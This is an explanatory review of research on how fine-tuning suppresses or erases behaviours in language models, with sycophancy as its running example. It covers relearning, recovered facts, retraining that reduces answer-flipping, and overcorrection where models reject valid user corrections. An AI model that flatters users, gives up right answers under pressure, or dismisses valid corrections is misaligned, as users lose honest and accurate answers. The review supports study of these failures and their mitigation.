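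Luo and colleagues ran the fine-tuning at three learning rates. The time to suppress the deleted rules varied as $1/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, as expected if a steady push suppresses them. The time to lose their representations varied as $1/\eta^2$, as expected if random drift erases them. Halving the learning rate therefore doubles the time to suppression and quadruples the time to erasure, which lengthens the period when a behaviour is suppressed but not erased. To use invented figures, a behaviour that disappears from the output after 1,000 updates and from the representations after 100,000 would instead take 2,000 and 400,000.

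A further experiment supports the drift explanation. The researchers changed the training loss so that it stopped pushing down tokens that were already very unlikely. The rate of deleted rules then stopped falling, but the representations decayed on the same schedule as before, so continued suppression didn't destroy them. Pulling the weights back towards their pretrained values delayed or prevented the loss of the representations. Weight decay, a common technique that shrinks all the weights towards zero, made them disappear sooner when it was strong enough. A developer could in principle use weight decay to erase flattery, but it would probably also damage other abilities that the new training data doesn't exercise.

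The relearning test resembles the savings experiment with mice. Luo and colleagues retrained the fine-tuned model on the full set of rules and counted the steps until the deleted ones returned. When retraining began after suppression but before the representations had decayed, the model relearned the upper three levels of rules much faster than a new network learned them. When retraining began at the end of the long fine-tuning run, only the top level still had an advantage. The lowest level never had this advantage, because a new network learns it within very few steps, whereas the fine-tuned model first has to undo the suppression. The test used a single training run. Relearning also began to slow while the representations were still intact, so slower relearning alone doesn't prove that anything has been erased.

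Luo and colleagues repeated the main measurements on ordinary language. They trained a 34-million-parameter model on text that mixed English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. The model almost stopped writing French well before 100 steps, but signs that it was losing its internal knowledge of French appeared only after about 100 steps. A model fine-tuned for 100 steps recovered its French almost immediately when trained on the mixed text again, but after 1,000 steps it recovered little faster than a model that had seen only English. Those 1,000 steps used about 1 per cent as much text as pretraining, so erasure can be fairly quick in a small model. English and Turkish gave similar results. In two released coding models, retrained to use one style of formatting, suppression came before loss only in some cases.

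All these experiments used supervised fine-tuning on a narrower set of examples. Reward training could have different effects, because the model learns nothing from a request when all its sampled answers are frank (see the policy-gradient account). Updates from other requests may still cause drift.

Erasure may not be desirable for flattery. In the late stage of Luo and colleagues' experiment, the models could no longer make sense of sequences containing the deleted rules. An assistant that had lost its representation of flattery might be unable to recognise it in a salesman's email or write a flattering courtier for a play. A developer probably wants the assistant to keep that knowledge but stop flattering its users.

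### Facts that disappear and return

Forgetting can partly reverse while a model continues training on new material. In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on invented biographies until it knew all the facts in two sets, A and B. They then fine-tuned it on facts about new people, with answers that overlapped with those in set B but not set A. Its recall of set A collapsed before it had learned the new facts, then partly recovered as it learned them, although set A never appeared in training again. A slower, lasting decline followed.

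Palit and colleagues reproduced this sequence in a much simpler network. If facts share a good deal of structure, the early updates move the internal state $h_{\text{old}}$ of every old fact by about the same amount:

$$\frac{d h_{\text{old}}}{dt} \approx -\alpha\,\bar{\delta}_{\text{new}}$$

Here $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how much structure the facts share, and $\bar{\delta}_{\text{new}}$ is the average error signal from the new facts. The shift favours the part of the vocabulary that contains the new answers, so the model does worse on the facts in set A. But those facts all shift together and keep their positions relative to one another. Even at the lowest point, for most facts in set A, the model still ranked the correct answer first among the answers in their part of the vocabulary.

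The recovery of the old facts depends on normalisation, a standard step that holds each internal state to a fixed length. Because the length is fixed, a large shift shared across facts shrinks the details that distinguish one fact from another. This does little harm while the model's guesses about the new people are wrong. Once the model has learned the individual answers, the shift makes them harder to tell apart, so training reverses it, which also makes the old facts accessible again. Smaller changes specific to each fact keep accumulating and cause the lasting loss.

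Interventions support this account. Subtracting the common shift prevented the collapse in the transformer trained on biographies. In a pretrained language model, removing a single direction from each weight update restored old facts. When the new answers came from the whole vocabulary, there was a slow decline rather than a collapse.

If training on frank verdicts works partly through a general shift towards criticism, later training on something else could reverse that shift and bring the praise back, even without any flattering examples. This is an extrapolation from facts to behaviour that Palit and colleagues did not test. It still gives developers a reason to repeat sycophancy tests after every later stage of training, including stages unrelated to tone.

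How long a trace lasts may depend on whether later training still uses it. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) trained speech recognition models on one language and then switched to another, imitating children adopted abroad. After a switch from German to French, the model's processing of German speech became almost useless for predicting the next piece of a transcript. Accuracy was 25.9 per cent, compared with 25.4 per cent when the researchers shuffled the audio representations. Yet across the experiments, models that had switched languages relearned their first language 14 per cent faster than models that had never heard it. The traces were mainly in the earliest layers, which process basic features of sound. Those features are also useful for the second language, which may be why the traces lasted when so much of the French in Luo and colleagues' model did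 not.

The speed of relearning has to be compared with the speed of the original learning. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, set the neurons most closely associated with place names to zero in a small language model. Its score for recognising names fell from 0.937 to 0.034, then returned to 0.915 after two passes through the training data. This shows that removing the parts of a network that carry a concept gives little protection if the network is trained on the concept again, but not that much of the old learning had survived, because the original fine-tuning had taken only three passes.

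### Where the comparison with animals holds

The closest match between animals and networks is savings, the ability to quickly relearn something after it has disappeared from behaviour. In networks, researchers can also inspect the representations that remain.

The evidence on renewal is mixed. Luo and colleagues cite earlier studies in which a different prompt brought back abilities that fine-tuning had suppressed, much as returning a rat to its training cage brings back lever pressing. In their own test, they gave the fine-tuned model the first half of a sequence containing deleted rules, and it completed the sequence almost entirely with permitted rules. But every rule in the original language was chosen at random, so a deleted rule early in a sequence had never been a sign that more would follow. The rat, however, had been rewarded for pressing the lever in its training cage. A fairer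 test of renewal in an assistant would use a request that closely resembles the ones on which flattery used to score well.

Retraining may also create such a boundary. If all the frank examples share a recognisable format, the model can learn to be frank only in that format. The rats in the abrupt extinction group seem to have done something similar, treating extinction as a separate situation. Mixing frank examples into ordinary conversations should make this less likely.

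A released model can't show spontaneous recovery in the strict sense. Its weights don't change while it sits unused, so time alone can't revive a behaviour. The recovery that Palit and colleagues found looks similar, but further training caused it.

A language model can also form temporary associations within a single text, and these can be extinguished completely. Qiao (2025), in *Attention as Conditioning*, shows that one variety of linear attention, a simplified form of the mechanism transformers use to draw on earlier text, follows a standard equation from the study of animal learning. For a single cue, this equation matches the stored-value rule, so the association fades towards zero once the outcome stops. Qiao proves that unrelated material later in the text can't restore the association, and notes that savings disappear too because the rule erases the trace. Tests on trained models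 with several layers also found no spontaneous recovery. These results concern associations formed while reading, not what training stores in a model's weights, and the equation has no exact counterpart in the softmax attention that most large models use.

Irregular reward usually makes an animal's behaviour harder to undo, but it may make a language model's behaviour easier to undo. In the two-answer model of praise and frankness, reversing a policy takes as long as building it did if the reward gaps are equal. If training ran for a fixed number of updates but rewarded praise only half the time, the average gap would be half as large and the policy would be less firm. A full-sized reward for frankness would then reverse the policy in half as many updates as it took to build. The two-answer model has no equivalent of an animal's difficulty in noticing that the rewards have stopped.

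### How well retraining works in practice

Retraining can work very well, measured by what a model writes. Calibration rewards nearly eliminated overconfidence on the task used in training, and results for sycophancy are comparable. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) trained a model on true-or-false questions in which the user stated a view. Under pressure from the user, the share of answers that flipped fell from 23 to 4 per cent, and accuracy rose from 80 to 93 per cent.

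Their reward needs no answer key. The model answers each question many times, and each attempt includes a prediction of how the other attempts will answer. An answer earns a bonus of

$$\ln\frac{\text{actual share of attempts giving that answer}}{\text{predicted share}}$$

and a second term rewards accurate predictions. If 70 per cent of attempts answer "false" when the typical prediction was 50 per cent, each of them gains 0.34, while those that answer "true" lose 0.51. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions and with a large enough group, an honest answer earns more on average than a sycophantic one. The reward draws out what the model already believes, so it can't correct a misconception that the model shares with the user. It also depends on many attempts at a question with fixed answers, which makes it hard to apply to praise for a business plan. The method did about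 as well as fine-tuning on synthetic examples with known answers, but used considerably more computing power.

The cause of an improvement between released models is harder to identify, because a new model may differ from the old one in its pretraining, example answers and rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI scored several generations of models on traits such as truthfulness, fairness and awareness of risk. The combined score rose from o3 to GPT-5 Thinking and again to GPT-5.5 Thinking, although openness to correction remained a relative weakness. These scores do not measure sycophancy rates. Anthropic did report a drop in sycophancy for Claude Sonnet 5, but the new model may never have learned to flatter as strongly, in which case the drop is not evidence about unlearning.

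### Overcorrection

A model can become less sycophantic by ignoring users more often. Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, using 1,000 questions that the models had first answered wrongly. The user then suggested the right answer, adding "I am not sure", and the researchers counted how often the model accepted it.

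The table shows those results alongside accuracy when the user's question contained an error, all as percentages. Such an error reduced the untreated Mistral 7B's accuracy from 48.4 to 8.1 per cent and the untreated Qwen2.5 7B's from 56.7 to 11.5 per cent.

| Method | Mistral, right despite user's error | Mistral, accepts valid correction | Qwen2.5, right despite user's error | Qwen2.5, accepts valid correction |
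|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to reason step by step | 9.3 | 60.9 | 7.5 | 73.3 |
| Fine-tuning on examples of disagreement | 23.8 | 27.4 | 21.6 | 46.7 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 31.4 | 35.9 | 37.0 | 50.2 |
| SMART | 42.6 | 64.8 | 50.3 | 79.6 |

Fine-tuning on examples of disagreement roughly doubled or tripled resistance to users' errors, but the models then rejected most valid corrections. Models that were only prompted to reason accepted far more of them. SMART, Beigi and colleagues' own method, did well on both measures. It searches for varied chains of reasoning, then rewards the model for the final result and for how much each step reduces uncertainty about the right answer. Because the reward depends on reaching the right answer, the model isn't rewarded simply for disagreeing.

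How much overcorrection reduces accuracy depends on how often users are right when they object. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and users object to all 30 wrong answers and 10 of the right ones. A model that always gives in ends with 90 right answers. A model that resists every mistaken objection but accepts only 27.4 per cent of the valid ones ends with about 78. If users instead object to 30 right answers and 10 wrong ones, the model that always gives in ends with 50 and the resistant model with about 73. A test that includes only mistaken users will therefore always favour the resistant model.

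The improvements also transferred poorly to other forms of sycophancy. When Beigi and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA2 to disagree with errors in users' questions, it kept a right answer under a later challenge only 8.2 per cent of the time, compared with 12.4 per cent without the fine-tuning. Another method, which adjusts only the parts of the network most associated with sycophancy, raised that figure to 30.7 per cent, but it fell to 15.3 per cent when the researchers reworded the challenge. SMART's figure fell from 51.6 to 38.9 per cent. The retraining may never have affected the model's response to the new wording, which would look like renewal judging by its answers alone.

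### Making good behaviour last

Developers want some behaviours to survive later pressure, and Jagadeesh and colleagues tried to make such behaviours last. They replaced 5 per cent of a model's ordinary reinforcement learning data with realistic conversations that rewarded 15 beneficial traits, including honesty about uncertainty and openness to correction. A comparison model received the same amount of training on ordinary data alone. On 53 other tests of alignment, safety and health advice, the model trained on these conversations scored higher on 44 and significantly worse on three. Its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher.

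The benefits spread beyond the training topics and depended more on what was rewarded than on what the conversations were about. A version whose added conversations were all about health improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. When the researchers kept the mixed conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits, they found no significant improvement on any of ten representative tests.

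To test whether a trained trait persisted, researchers gave a trait-trained model and a comparison model a prompt asking for misleading medical advice. The comparison model's average score on five health tests fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trait-trained model's fell only from 0.455 to about 0.336. A prompt asking for careful advice raised both models' scores by about 0.09, so the training had not made the model resist instructions in general.

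The researchers also fine-tuned the trait-trained model on bad medical advice, along with an earlier version that had not been through this reinforcement learning. Scores on a health test fell by similar amounts, 0.31 for the trait-trained model and 0.35 for the earlier version. On general questions about alignment, the trait-trained model's score fell by only 0.07, compared with 0.46 for the earlier version. The harmful training changed the behaviour it targeted in both models but spread much less to other behaviour in the trait-trained one.

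That last comparison can't show that the beneficial traits were responsible, because the earlier version also lacked the ordinary reinforcement learning. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a large amount of reinforcement learning of any kind may entrench a model's behaviour. If so, the same training could make flattery just as persistent when the reward favours it.
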